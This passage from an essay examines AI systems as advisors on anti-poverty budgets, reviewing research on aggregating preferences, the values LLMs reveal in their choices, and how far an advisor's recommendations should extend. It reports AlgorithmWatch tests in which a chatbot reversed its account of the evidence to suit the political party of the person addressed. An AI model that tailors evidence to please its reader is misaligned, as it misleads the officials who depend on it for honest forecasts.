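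Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind in *WeBuildAI* (2019), before today's language models were available. They worked with an American service that delivers donated food to charities. Donors, volunteers, recipient charities and the service's staff each built a model of their views on who should get a delivery, and the models voted on each delivery using a Borda count. Lee and colleagues reported that this made both the procedure and the distribution of food fairer. The people who ate the food were not among the four groups, so the charities had to represent them.

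An AI system can also design a rule and let people vote on it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with a four-player investment game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In most groups, one player received ten coins per round and the other three received fewer. Everyone could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee shared it out.

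Suppose the rich player puts in five of her ten coins, and three poor players each put in both of their two. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar ideas of fairness divide it very differently:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

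Under the last rule, the rich player gets back half of what she put in, so she has a reason to stop contributing. A rule can fail because people think it is unfair, or because it leaves them with less to share.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how real people played and voted, then had an AI system search by trial and error for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. The rule it found rewarded players according to the share of their own coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

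New players tried the AI's rule alongside each of its rivals and voted on which to play again for money. It won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment in proportion to the coins each player put in, and 54.5% against payment in proportion to the share of their own coins each player put in. In the most unequal groups it got only 47.4% against this last rule, though the difference was not reliable. It also won 63.3% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

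Koster and colleagues trained their first system on simulated players that imitated human behaviour. They trained a second on simulated players that only maximised their own earnings, and it heavily favoured the poor players in unequal groups. The rich players then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of people preferred the first system's rule. A system trained to find a popular rule can therefore fail to find one if it predicts people's reactions poorly.

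This is good evidence that an AI system can find a popular compromise in a simple game. The players came from the UK and the US, and the game lasted 20 to 30 minutes. In unequal groups the poor players always outnumbered the rich one, so helping the poor could win votes. Where poor people are a small minority, an advisor that maximised votes might ignore them. Koster and colleagues recognise this risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to keep responsibility for carrying out policy.

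The veil of ignorance protects A in a different way, since anyone choosing behind it might turn out to be her. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, 2023). Participants chose a principle for an AI system, some without knowing their own position. Those who didn't know it more often chose a principle that put the worst-off first, and were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk.

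The finding about risk bears on the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. If people behind the veil had helped the worst-off only to insure themselves, the result should have come mainly from the most cautious participants. It apparently didn't, so the veil seems to have made people think about fairness as well as their own chances. Google DeepMind (2023), where most of the researchers worked, calls the veil a way to find consensus when a group has diverse opinions. The result is weaker, because the veil made one answer more common but not unanimous, and people who chose differently would still need a vote.

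The AI in these studies assisted with a harvesting task, which is very different from setting a national budget. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say they would like to see the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and across more regions and cultures. They also say it is still an open question how to run a fair and inclusive process for choosing an AI's values.

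### Teaching one system many people's judgements

Later researchers have tried to build disagreement into AI systems, an approach called pluralistic alignment. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) summarises three versions. A system can present several reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective the user asks for, or give answers in the same proportions as the population holds them.

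A ministry could use an advisor that presents the case for each option, or one that ranks the options by the view the ministry favours. An advisor that matches the population's spread of views is useful for predicting survey results, but less useful for writing a budget. If 40% of citizens want Option 1 and the advisor recommends it to four ministers in ten, it hasn't found a compromise, because each minister can spend the money only once.

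AllotNet, the system that Nowak describes in a paper dated November 2026, is the closest of these projects to anti-poverty policy. Nowak wants aid to be distributed by rules that reflect the judgement of many cultures rather than the preferences of whoever wrote the code. Allot, the study behind it, gives participants 27 dilemmas, in six languages, about who should get help when the budget can't cover everyone. Participants can pick a recipient and, in some dilemmas, split the money or refuse to choose.

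Most systems that learn from people's choices fit one score to everybody. When groups of people choose for different reasons that the system can't observe, that score works like a Borda count across the groups. It may rank an option that harms a minority first, or produce a rule that none of the groups holds. AllotNet instead learns eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria and estimates how well each set fits a participant. Someone checking the system can read the weights directly and see, for example, whether a preference for one's own group is concentrated in one set.

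Nowak has not yet trained AllotNet on real people's judgements. He trained it on 5.6 million simulated sessions, with moral views he had planted in advance, and checked whether it could recover them. It recovered the planted order of the seven criteria exactly and sorted the simulated people into their groups moderately well. But he had planted eight groups, the same number as the system's sets of weights, so the test was well matched to the model. Real people may not fall into eight groups or weigh criteria so regularly. The live study had collected only 46 trial sessions from 12 people, and he set them all aside as internal testing. Nowak expects a simpler statistical model to suit the amount of data the real study will produce.

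Even perfect knowledge of people's judgements wouldn't settle who gets help. AllotNet's planner ranks combinations of households and aid packages by how much need each meets per dollar. Nowak found that when two households score as equally needy, the planner ranks the smaller one higher because it costs less to help. People might judge that large families deserve the same priority, yet the queue would still put them later. Nowak would let the system prepare a queue for a person to review, but not reject anyone. This leaves the last decision with a person, but a reviewer who works quickly through thousands of cases may rarely change the order.

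Another approach is to drop the idea of one procedure for everybody. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing under many centres of oversight, with communities choosing the aims. They warn that a system built to improve people's lives becomes paternalistic if it hides its values and steers users towards them. Letting forty countries set their own objectives would avoid imposing one theory on all of them, but it wouldn't help A, B, C and D, who share a single budget. If the "user" who chooses the aims is the ministry, A may also have no more say than before.

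### What a vote leaves untouched

A vote among three options is fair only to people whose concerns those options cover. Mushkani argues that AI systems can represent many opinions and still fix the categories in which people have to express them. He calls this ontological flattening, which means turning a disputed concept into a single technical label that people cannot challenge.

One of his examples is a project to make AI-generated images of public spaces more inclusive. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared 37,710 pairs of images. People favoured the resulting model over the original more often than not, but many comparisons ended in "neutral". A neutral answer could mean that the two images were equally good, that the participant was torn, or that a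 picture can't show whether a place is safe. The training method turned the judgements into simple preferences by majority vote, so it could not preserve those differences.

An anti-poverty advisor could do the same. The budget committee can vote fairly on Options 1, 2 and 3 without ever hearing about a problem like the Tanzanian tax on unsold goats. AllotNet has a similar problem. Nowak is withholding the names of its seven criteria until August 2030 so that they don't influence participants' answers. That is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but until then nobody outside the project can object that a criterion is missing.

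The objection could go too far, because every budget needs categories and a ministry can't reopen all of them each year. Mushkani accepts this, and thinks simplification is acceptable if the people affected know the reasons for it, can see what it leaves out and have a way to change it. He also accepts limits on what people may propose, such as excluding views that deny others equal standing. These requirements are reasonable, but he hasn't shown that meeting them leads to better decisions. His three cases all come from his own research on streets and public spaces, and nobody has tested his proposed system of checks on an outside project.

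Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences are the right thing to combine. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking leaves those reasons out. Suppose B and a ministry economist both rank Option 1 first. B wants the dollar, while the economist thinks the headcount is the fairest measure of progress. A vote counts these as the same opinion, although new evidence about the headcount might change the economist's mind but not B's.

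Some values may also have no exchange rate. Some of IDinsight's respondents implied this by refusing every trade between children's lives and cash. Tan and colleagues suggest allowing incomplete rankings, which would describe these respondents more accurately but leave the ministry with more pairs of options that it can't rank.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" mainly proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, rather than with people's combined preferences, much as people expect doctors and accountants to follow the standards of their professions. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. For a policy advisor, the standards might include reporting who loses from each option and never adjusting a forecast to please the minister. Those who want to reduce the number of poor people, help the poorest first or expand what people are able to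 do and be could agree on both standards, since neither favours any of their views.

Negotiating the standards would bring back some of the same problems. People would have to decide who takes part, and they might disagree about whether an adviser should help with a policy that harms a minority. They would probably agree about honesty more easily than about welfare weights, because the same standards would apply to many future budgets and nobody could be sure whom those standards would favour. But the agreed standards would not determine whether the adviser should recommend Option 1, 2 or 3, so the committee would still have to vote.

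## Which values current AI systems bring to policy advice

A committee can take months to agree on an objective, so an official with a deadline may instead describe the four-person country to a chatbot and ask how to spend the $1.20. If he doesn't say whether he cares most about the headcount, the poorest person or children's health, the answer will still favour some goal, and which one depends on tendencies the system acquired in training.

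Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human-written text, and developers then train them further to give better answers. Neither stage requires anyone to choose a welfare function. To find out what a model favours, researchers infer weights from its choices, as economists did from PROGRESA's ranking of households.

### The worth of a life in different countries

An aid agency that compares health programmes in two countries needs an advisor that counts deaths in both equally. Asking the advisor whether it does so is a poor test, because a model may deny any preference and still show one in its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore gave models pairs of outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, several times over, and fitted this formula to the answers:

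P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μₓ is the average score of outcome x, σₓ is how much that score varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the difference into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average score, the model picks each half the time. In the main experiment, with 500 outcomes and 23 models, the scores fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1% of sampled triples.

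For exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then scores 2.3, the same as about ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The study reports roughly this ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

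Because of the logarithm, a small change in the scores changes the rate a lot. If b for Japan were 1.6, five American lives would be enough. The curve also implies that lives don't have a constant value in these choices, even among people from one country. Going from one life to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred, whereas an impartial welfare maximiser would count every life the same.

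*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such choices stay the same when a model is doing a different task. Five models had to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task. The 50 outcomes included sums of money and preventing one death in each of seven regions. This experiment and a second one on opinions about countries produced more than 1.2 million decisions.

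The outcomes ranked in broadly the same order across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from two tasks, where 1 means identical. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank by more than chance would explain between at least two of the tasks, and the exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. For rates between money and human lives, that ratio was 1.89.

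Part of the earlier claim still holds. Models' choices fit a fairly consistent order, at least for very different outcomes such as a nuclear war and a small debt. But reporting one exchange rate as a fixed property of a model is misleading, because the rate changes when the model is writing something else.

The newer study doesn't refute the ten-to-one figure. Trhlik and colleagues did not retest GPT-4o, and they defined an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' scores, not as the number of lives needed to balance one other life. Even if the two measures were the same, a shift of 2.47 times would not turn ten to one into equality. GPT-4o's choices probably did favour some nationalities in the original test, but the size of that bias in a policy memo is unknown, and none of the newer study's five tasks was policy advice.

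A 1.89-fold shift can change a ranking only when the options are close. By GiveWell's weights, malaria medicine is too far ahead of cash for a shift of this size to reverse their ranking, but the same shift could easily reverse the ranking of two health programmes if one scored 50% higher than the other.

The models' answers weren't neutral when the task was left out, either. In the experiment on countries, Trhlik and colleagues asked questions such as which country has the more interesting culture. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured richer countries more when they had no task and poorer countries more when they were writing a video script. These questions are very different from deciding how to divide an aid budget.

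### Dividing a national budget

Dividing a budget, which ministries do every year, is a more usual request than choosing between lives. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. Each model received the size of the budget and a short description of the country's problems, and answered six times per country, which gave 48 budgets.

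| Area | Approximate actual share | Average share in the models' budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% |
| Children and family | 8–10% | 6% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% |

Pensions got about a third of their actual share and housing about four times its share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think this is because models reflect public discussion, where housing gets more attention than pensions. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were responding to their prompts, which described a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in Germany's large cities.

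The categories also explain part of the pension gap. The five areas in the table make up roughly 86% of the actual budgets, which leaves little for the other seven, such as education, justice and the environment. The models had to fund all 12, and put about 40% of the money into those seven. If we compare only the five areas, pensions get about 25% of the money in the models' budgets and 49% in the actual ones. The models still gave pensions only about half their actual share, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figure.

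The study shows that the models' priorities differ from those of two governments, but not whose priorities are better. Much of Spain's pension spending honours promises to people who paid contributions for decades, and cutting it by two-thirds would leave many of them poor. But existing budgets also contain old political bargains, so departing from one isn't necessarily an error. An adviser who only reproduced existing budgets couldn't help a minister who wanted to change them.

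The differences among the models are harder to justify. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% of the budget to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion. The share DeepSeek allocated to health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests. A ministry that asked one company's model once would not see any of this variation.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same budget for both countries, even though the prompts described different problems. Only Claude adapted its budget much. A developer's home country was a poor guide to its model's priorities, since the two most similar models were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

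In April 2026, the researchers tested models that were already old, GPT-4o from 2024 and a version of Claude from May 2025. Spain and Germany are also rich countries with large pension systems, so we can infer little from these shares about what a model would propose for Malawi. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán leave poorer countries to future work.

### Forecasts that lean one way

Even if the minister states an objective, the advisor's forecasts may be more reliable for one side of a political argument than for the other. Supporters of government intervention and supporters of markets often expect different results from the same policy. For example, supporters of intervention may expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while supporters of markets expect it to reduce hiring.

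*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each stating how one thing affected another. Four language models judged what each ideological side would expect, without seeing the result. The two sides would disagree, by the models' judgments, about 1,056 findings. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of these, and the researchers asked 20 models to predict those results.

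Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention than when it favoured markets. Commercial models averaged 72.5% on the pro-intervention findings and 64.1% on the pro-market ones, while open models, which anyone can download, averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. The average gap was one percentage point for trade and 14.7 points for welfare and redistribution, the field that includes poverty, although that field had only about 90 findings.

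The gap remained when Lee and colleagues compared findings of similar difficulty. Two economics professors checked a sample of the labels and accepted more than 90% of them. But 57.7% of the published results favoured intervention, as did 59.5% of the models' predictions. An economist with no political preference who chose the more common result whenever she was unsure would also be more accurate on results that favoured intervention.

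Even if the gap comes from this habit, the advice is more likely to be wrong in a country where the market-oriented forecast is right, and the minister may mistake it for a plain summary of the evidence. The published findings may also be a skewed sample, as Lee and colleagues admit, because researchers choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to print.

Not every model leans towards intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured markets, and the most recent models in the study generally moved in that direction. A ministry that corrected newer models for the average bias of older ones might therefore introduce a new bias.

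The test also covers only the direction of an effect, and many decisions depend on its size. Suppose an advisor predicts that A will work as much as before if she gets the whole $1.20, when she will actually work a little less. Option 2 would still be better than Option 1 despite her small loss of earnings, so the advisor could still recommend the right programme. An advisor could also predict the direction correctly, misjudge the size, and recommend the wrong programme.

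### Attitudes to inequality

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) tests which forecasts make a model approve of a policy. Chupilkin told GPT-4o-mini that it was a minister or central bank governor in "Country X" and asked it to score policies from 0 to 100. Each policy came with a higher or lower forecast for each of seven outcomes, which gave 128 combinations for each of five policies, or 640 scenarios. The model scored every scenario 100 times, and Chupilkin then used a regression to estimate each forecast's effect on the score.

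A forecast of high unemployment lowered the score by 16 points. Higher inequality and more environmental harm each lowered it by about 14 points, a risk of bank failures by 13, high public debt by 9 and high inflation by 7. Higher growth raised it by only 3 points. Chupilkin repeated the test for one of the five policies, a fiscal stimulus, with four other models, and unemployment had the largest effect in all of them.

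He concludes that the models lean left on economic policy, but the forecasts did not test growth and inequality equally. Growth rose in both versions, by either 2 percentage points or 0.5, so even the worse forecast was an improvement, whereas inequality rose in one version and fell in the other. Whether the models gave growth too little weight depends on how much extra inequality 1.5 points of growth is worth, which is a question about values. A minister in a country too poor to end poverty by redistribution alone might reasonably give growth more weight than these models did.

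Two of the same models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appear much less egalitarian in Hosseini and Khanna's *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers asked four models to divide items fairly among people who valued them differently. Human participants in an earlier experiment had often chosen the division that made everyone as equally satisfied as possible, but the models rarely did. When the instructions didn't mention fairness, the models tended to maximise total satisfaction.

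When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a menu of possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one. Recognising an equal division takes less calculation than finding one, so without a menu the models may have failed to find the division they would have picked from it. Whatever the reason, an AI advisor could apply a different idea of fairness when it draws up its own list of programmes than when a ministry supplies the list.

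The human participants' preference for equality isn't necessarily the right standard. In one of the paper's examples, two people can each receive items they value at 35 points, or one can receive 80 points' worth and the other 40. The first division is equal, but both people would be better off with the second.

### Who gets help first

St. Louis, in the United States, doesn't have enough supported housing for everyone who becomes homeless, so it uses questionnaires to put the most vulnerable households first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave language models the answers from real questionnaires. For about 40% of all possible pairs of households, a model judged which one needed help more, and an algorithm turned these judgements into a full ranking. The researchers then repeated the whole process.

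The two rankings from the same model were only weakly correlated, at 0.03 to 0.48 depending on the model and on whether the households were single adults, families or young people. The correlation with the city's official scores was close to zero, between −0.20 and 0.22.

Such a ranking reflects hardly any values, because a family near the top in the first run could be near the bottom in the second. It works more like a lottery, which can be a fair way to choose among people with equal claims, but here the applicants and the caseworker would think that somebody had assessed the applicants' need.

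Confidentiality rules limited Pokharel and colleagues to two small models run on their own computers. Larger models may well be more consistent. The official scores are also a questionable standard, since critics say they are biased against some groups. For families and young people, the scores were little better than chance at predicting which households caseworkers would help.

Eight other models, including GPT-4, chose which household in each of ten pairs from public data should get long-term housing with support and which should get emergency shelter. When the models saw only predictions of which household was more likely to become homeless again, seven of the eight tended to favour the one at lower risk, which is close to the opposite of the city's rule. When they had fuller information about the households, their choices were mixed, much like those of members of the public who had done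 the same task.

The city's rule and the seven models' choices differ in the same way as the two sides of the dispute over cash in Kenya, where the most deprived households were often not the ones that would gain most. Either principle can be defended, but St. Louis chose its own through a political process. A caseworker who relied on one of the seven models would have unknowingly replaced the city's principle with the model's.

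### From the model's answer to the minister's decision

A biased answer does harm only if it influences someone. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe two experiments by Fisher and colleagues (2024) in which people talked to a liberal, a conservative or a neutral model. According to their summary, participants gave opinions on political topics and divided a budget among four areas of government, before and after the conversation. Participants moved towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their original views. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

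Advice can change decisions even when it contains no opinion. In an earlier study that Pokharel and colleagues describe, 458 people chose which homeless households should get the better housing. Some saw predictions of which households were likely to become homeless again. The predictions moved undecided people towards the lower-risk households, although nobody had told participants to prefer them.

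These participants were not officials, who usually know more about the subject and have colleagues to check their work. Officials do use chatbots, though. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often uses them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Without the prompts, it is hard to see how anyone outside the ministry could check his conversations for bias.

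AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with the kind of request an official might write. In one case, it changed only the politician the text addressed, from a member of Germany's main centre-left party to a member of the main centre-right party. The chatbot reversed its answer about which policy the evidence best supported, although the prompt had repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. This didn't happen every time, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't claim to know how common it is.

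An advisor may reasonably adapt its recommendation to the minister's goals, but the evidence on what a policy does is the same whichever party she belongs to. If the advisor also adapts its account of the evidence, a minister who asks it to check her plan will mostly hear her own opinion again. AlgorithmWatch shows that officials use chatbots and that the answers can depend on who will read them, but the experiments on influence didn't study officials, so this evidence doesn't measure how much chatbots change officials' decisions.

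### Neutral compared with what

Each of these studies measures a model against a standard, and some standards are much easier to defend than others. Few people would defend an advisor that valued a life according to the person's nationality, or one that made more mistakes when the facts favoured one political side. But departing from Germany's budget or St. Louis's scores is a fault only if the budget or scores were right.

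An advisor can't avoid the problem by treating everyone the same. Splitting the $1.20 equally isn't neutral, because A, B, C and D would each get $0.30 even though D isn't poor. The poverty gap would fall only to 0.200, compared with 0.167 under Options 1 and 2. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because the ministry would probably repeat last year's budget.

A ministry can still test for neutrality in a narrower sense, by checking that the advice stays the same when irrelevant details change. It could describe the same four options in a memo and in a speech, list them in a different order, name a minister from another party, and ask each question ten times. If the advisor recommends Option 1 in the memo and Option 2 in the speech, at least one recommendation depends on something other than the facts and the ministry's goals. People who disagree about poverty can agree on this test.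 But an advisor that left out the same option every time would pass, so passing doesn't show that the advice is fair.

None of these studies tests advice for a low-income country. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025) comes closest, with a study of social security in China. The researchers removed the recommendations from ten research papers, had GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write new ones, and asked experts to compare them with the originals. The models were good at systematic policy design but weaker at balancing the interests of different groups and controlling financial risks. DeepSeek did better than GPT-4o. The study measured the quality of the recommendations but did not measure whose interests they favoured.

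It is therefore a guess whether a current system advising Malawi's finance ministry would prioritise the headcount, the poorest person or clean water. The ministry could learn more by running the test itself, using its own programmes and its officials' language, and repeating it whenever the developer replaces the model.

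## What an AI advisor should be allowed to recommend

A ministry that has tested its advisor for bias still has to decide how far the advice may go. The possible permissions run from forecasting alone to spending the money:

1. The advisor reports effects and uncertainty. For example, it tells the minister that Option 1 lowers the headcount from 0.75 to 0.25 if B and C receive their full payments.
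2. It removes dominated options, meaning any option that another one matches or beats on every measure under consideration.
3. It gives conditional recommendations, such as "if you care most about the poorest person, choose Option 2".
4. It names one option and states the values behind the choice.
5. It carries out the allocation, by deciding that A qualifies and sending her the $1.20.

### Which disagreements matter

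People who argue about a budget may disagree about the facts, how much each measure should count, which measures to consider, or who has the right to decide.

An advisor can report a policy's effects without settling any of these disagreements. A minister and her opponents can use the same forecast, and if economists dispute it, the advisor can report the range of estimates. RIAPA-AI stays close to reporting effects because Mukashov and colleagues restrict its language model to interpreting the economic model's numbers.

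An option is dominated if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The advisor can remove dominated options even when people disagree about how to weight the measures, because no weighting would put them ahead. But if people disagree about which measures to consider, the advisor should keep a dominated option that could do better on an added measure. It should also keep any option that would win under a forecast that informed people take seriously.

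Conditional advice can handle disagreement about weights and measures, because the advisor can give a separate recommendation for each view. If people also dispute the facts, the advice has to be conditional on those too. For example, a minister who values consumption logarithmically should choose Option 2 if A keeps all her money, but Option 1 if a lender takes half of it.

To recommend a single option, an AI advisor needs values chosen by someone with the authority to choose them. Citizens don't have to agree on those values, as long as parliament or another body they accept has settled the matter. If the ministry and a donor are still arguing about which of them decides, the advisor takes a side by recommending one option, unless every view in the dispute favours it.

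Carrying out the allocation requires all of this, as well as reliable judgements about individuals. Parliament may have decided to pay the poorest, but officials can still disagree about whether A is poorer than her neighbour. If the system is wrong about A, she goes hungry, so she needs a person who can hear her appeal and overrule the system. Nowak's rule that a machine may queue applicants but never reject them is a cautious version of this permission.

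### Dropping the fuel subsidy

Option 1 (cash for B and C) beats Option 4 (the fuel subsidy) on the headcount, the poverty gap, the squared gap and total consumption. The advisor can therefore drop the subsidy without asking the minister which of these measures she prefers.

But the same four measures would also rule out Option 3, clean water and child nutrition. Option 3 leaves consumption unchanged, so both cash options match or beat it on every measure. A ministry that listed only consumption measures would lose the option that most supporters of universal standards favour, and the advisor would report that nobody had needed to make a value judgement.

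Adding the multidimensional index keeps Option 3 on the list, because Option 3 does best on that measure. The subsidy still drops off the list because it does no better on the index than Option 1. That leaves Options 1, 2 and 3, each of which is best on a different measure.

The result also depends on the forecasts. If more than $0.20 of each cash option's $1.20 is lost to theft or administration, the subsidy adds more to total consumption than either cash option, and the advisor can no longer call the subsidy dominated. The advisor should show the minister this $0.20 threshold, since she may know better than the advisor how much money is usually lost.

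### Partial orderings and dominance tests

Amartya Sen gave this method a general form. Instead of demanding a complete ranking, he proposed ranking one option above another only where all the criteria under consideration agree. In symbols:

x is at least as good as y if Vᵢ(x) ≥ Vᵢ(y) for every criterion i

Here Vᵢ(x) is how well option x does on criterion i. The result is a partial ordering, like the one Korinek and Balwit fall back on. In the example, Option 1 ranks above Option 4, but Options 1, 2 and 3 are unranked against each other. Sen argued that even an incomplete ranking can rule out an option.

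The economist Anthony Atkinson showed how to check a family of welfare functions at once. For each option, the advisor lines people up from poorest to richest and adds up the consumption of the poorest person, the poorest two, and so on. If one option's running total is never below another's, it is at least as good under every welfare function that scores each person's consumption on the same curve, adds up the scores, and never gives a richer person's extra cent more weight than a poorer person's. Atkinson's result compared distributions with the same average, and later economists extended it to different averages.

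| | Poorest person | Poorest two | Poorest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: B and C to the line | 1.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 12.00 |
| Option 2: everything to A | 2.00 | 4.20 | 7.00 | 12.00 |
| Option 2 if A consumes only half | 1.60 | 3.60 | 6.40 | 11.40 |
| Option 3: water and nutrition | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.80 | 10.80 |
| Option 4: fuel subsidy | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.90 | 11.80 |

Option 2's totals are never below Option 1's, so moving money from richer to poorer people is enough to turn Option 1 into Option 2. In Option 1, people live on $1.00, $3.00, $3.00 and $5.00. If one person on $3.00 gives $0.80 to the poorest person and the other gives $0.20, the amounts become $2.00, $2.20, $2.80 and $5.00, the same as in Option 2. Anyone who thinks such transfers never make things worse must therefore rank Option 2 at least as high as Option 1 on consumption.

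This is why Option 2 beats Option 1 at every value of ε above zero. The minister only has to decide whether crossing the $3.00 line matters in itself, since that is the main reason to prefer Option 1 on these figures. But if a lender takes half of A's money, Option 2 does better for the poorest person but worse in every other column, so the test gives no ranking and the choice of ε matters again.

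Atkinson also applied the idea to poverty lines. An advisor can check every line in a range instead of defending one. At any line up to $5.00, Option 1 leaves no more people poor than the subsidy does. The subsidy does better only at lines between $5.00 and $5.90, because it lifts D over them. The two cash options can't be ranked this way. At a line of $1.50, Option 1 leaves one person poor and Option 2 leaves none, but at $2.50 Option 1 still leaves one and Option 2 leaves two.

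### Who decides which views count

Suppose D lives in the capital, where the government needs votes, and the minister asks the advisor to also consider support among urban voters. The subsidy does best on that measure, so no other option dominates it and it returns to the list. Any lobby can also get its programme back on the list by proposing a measure on which the programme does best.

The minister's request could mean two things. She may think that without the subsidy, riots will close the markets and A will lose a week's food. The advisor should test that forecast, since it concerns measures already on the list. Or she may just want her party to win. That isn't necessarily a bad motive, because wanting votes is part of how citizens control a government. But the measures already count D's extra $0.90 once, in total consumption. Counting it again as political support would give him extra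 weight because he is useful to the minister.

One reasonable rule is to put a measure on the list only if the person who proposes it will defend it in public. This would stop some self-serving requests, though a minister can usually defend keeping her party in power as a way to preserve stability. The rule helps least where a ruling elite controls both the list and the press.

Publishing the list is not enough either, because, as Mushkani points out, disclosure doesn't by itself transfer authority. If A reads the list and finds nothing about her children's hunger, she can complain, but she can't add a measure of it unless the ministry lets her. The ministry could at least record which measures it rejected and who had asked for them.

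When people dispute whether a measure belongs on the list, the safer default is to include it, because leaving it out can remove a good option before the minister sees it, while including it may only keep a bad one under consideration. If the list grows until every option beats each of the others on some measure, the advisor can still tell the minister that the subsidy is best only if she values urban support above all the other measures, which may make her reluctant to choose it.

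### Honest brokers and mapmakers

Human advisers faced the same problem long before AI. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow a decision to one preferred option, from an honest broker, who tries to widen or clarify the range of options. He accepts both roles in a democracy but objects to advisers who promote their own preference while claiming the science requires it.

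Pielke thinks an advisor's role should depend on the kind of disagreement. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so knowing its path nearly settles what to do. In a dispute about abortion, more facts may not help resolve it. Anti-poverty policy involves both situations. A ministry facing a cholera outbreak mostly needs to know which wells are contaminated, but it can't use a forecast to decide whether one person's gain matters more than the gains of two others.

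Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, build on this idea for large assessments of environmental policy. They want researchers to map several routes, each with its own objectives, policies and consequences, and politicians to choose among them. They reject the common division of labour in which politicians set the goals and experts find the best means, because people often can't judge a goal until they know what pursuing it would involve.

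A climate example shows how a goal can change. A government wants to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, so it taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. This leads to large plantations of energy crops, which raise food prices and may release carbon as farmers clear land. The government now has to add food security to its objectives, and it might even reconsider the 2°C goal. *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, includes fighting poverty among the objectives to check such policies against.

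The process has three stages. First, researchers and the people affected define the problem together. The researchers then explore the possible policies and their consequences, including side effects. After a public debate and a political decision, they return to check what the chosen policy did. In the four-person country, a minister might first ask for the lowest headcount, then change the objective after learning that this gives A nothing, whereas an advisor that only optimised the headcount would give her no reason to change it.

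Edenhofer and Kowarsch report that this model already guides, to some extent, the part of the UN's climate panel that assesses ways to cut emissions. Edenhofer co-chaired that group, so he knew its work from the inside but was not an independent judge of it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch offer no comparison showing that governments decide better with such a map. They also admit that the work is slow and laborious, which is one reason to expect AI to help.

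### Selection and wording still steer

Whoever draws the map still influences the decision. Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's warning that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other stakeholders to help select the routes, which should reflect opposing political views. This makes a one-sided map less likely, but it transfers some of the experts' power to the people who help select the routes.

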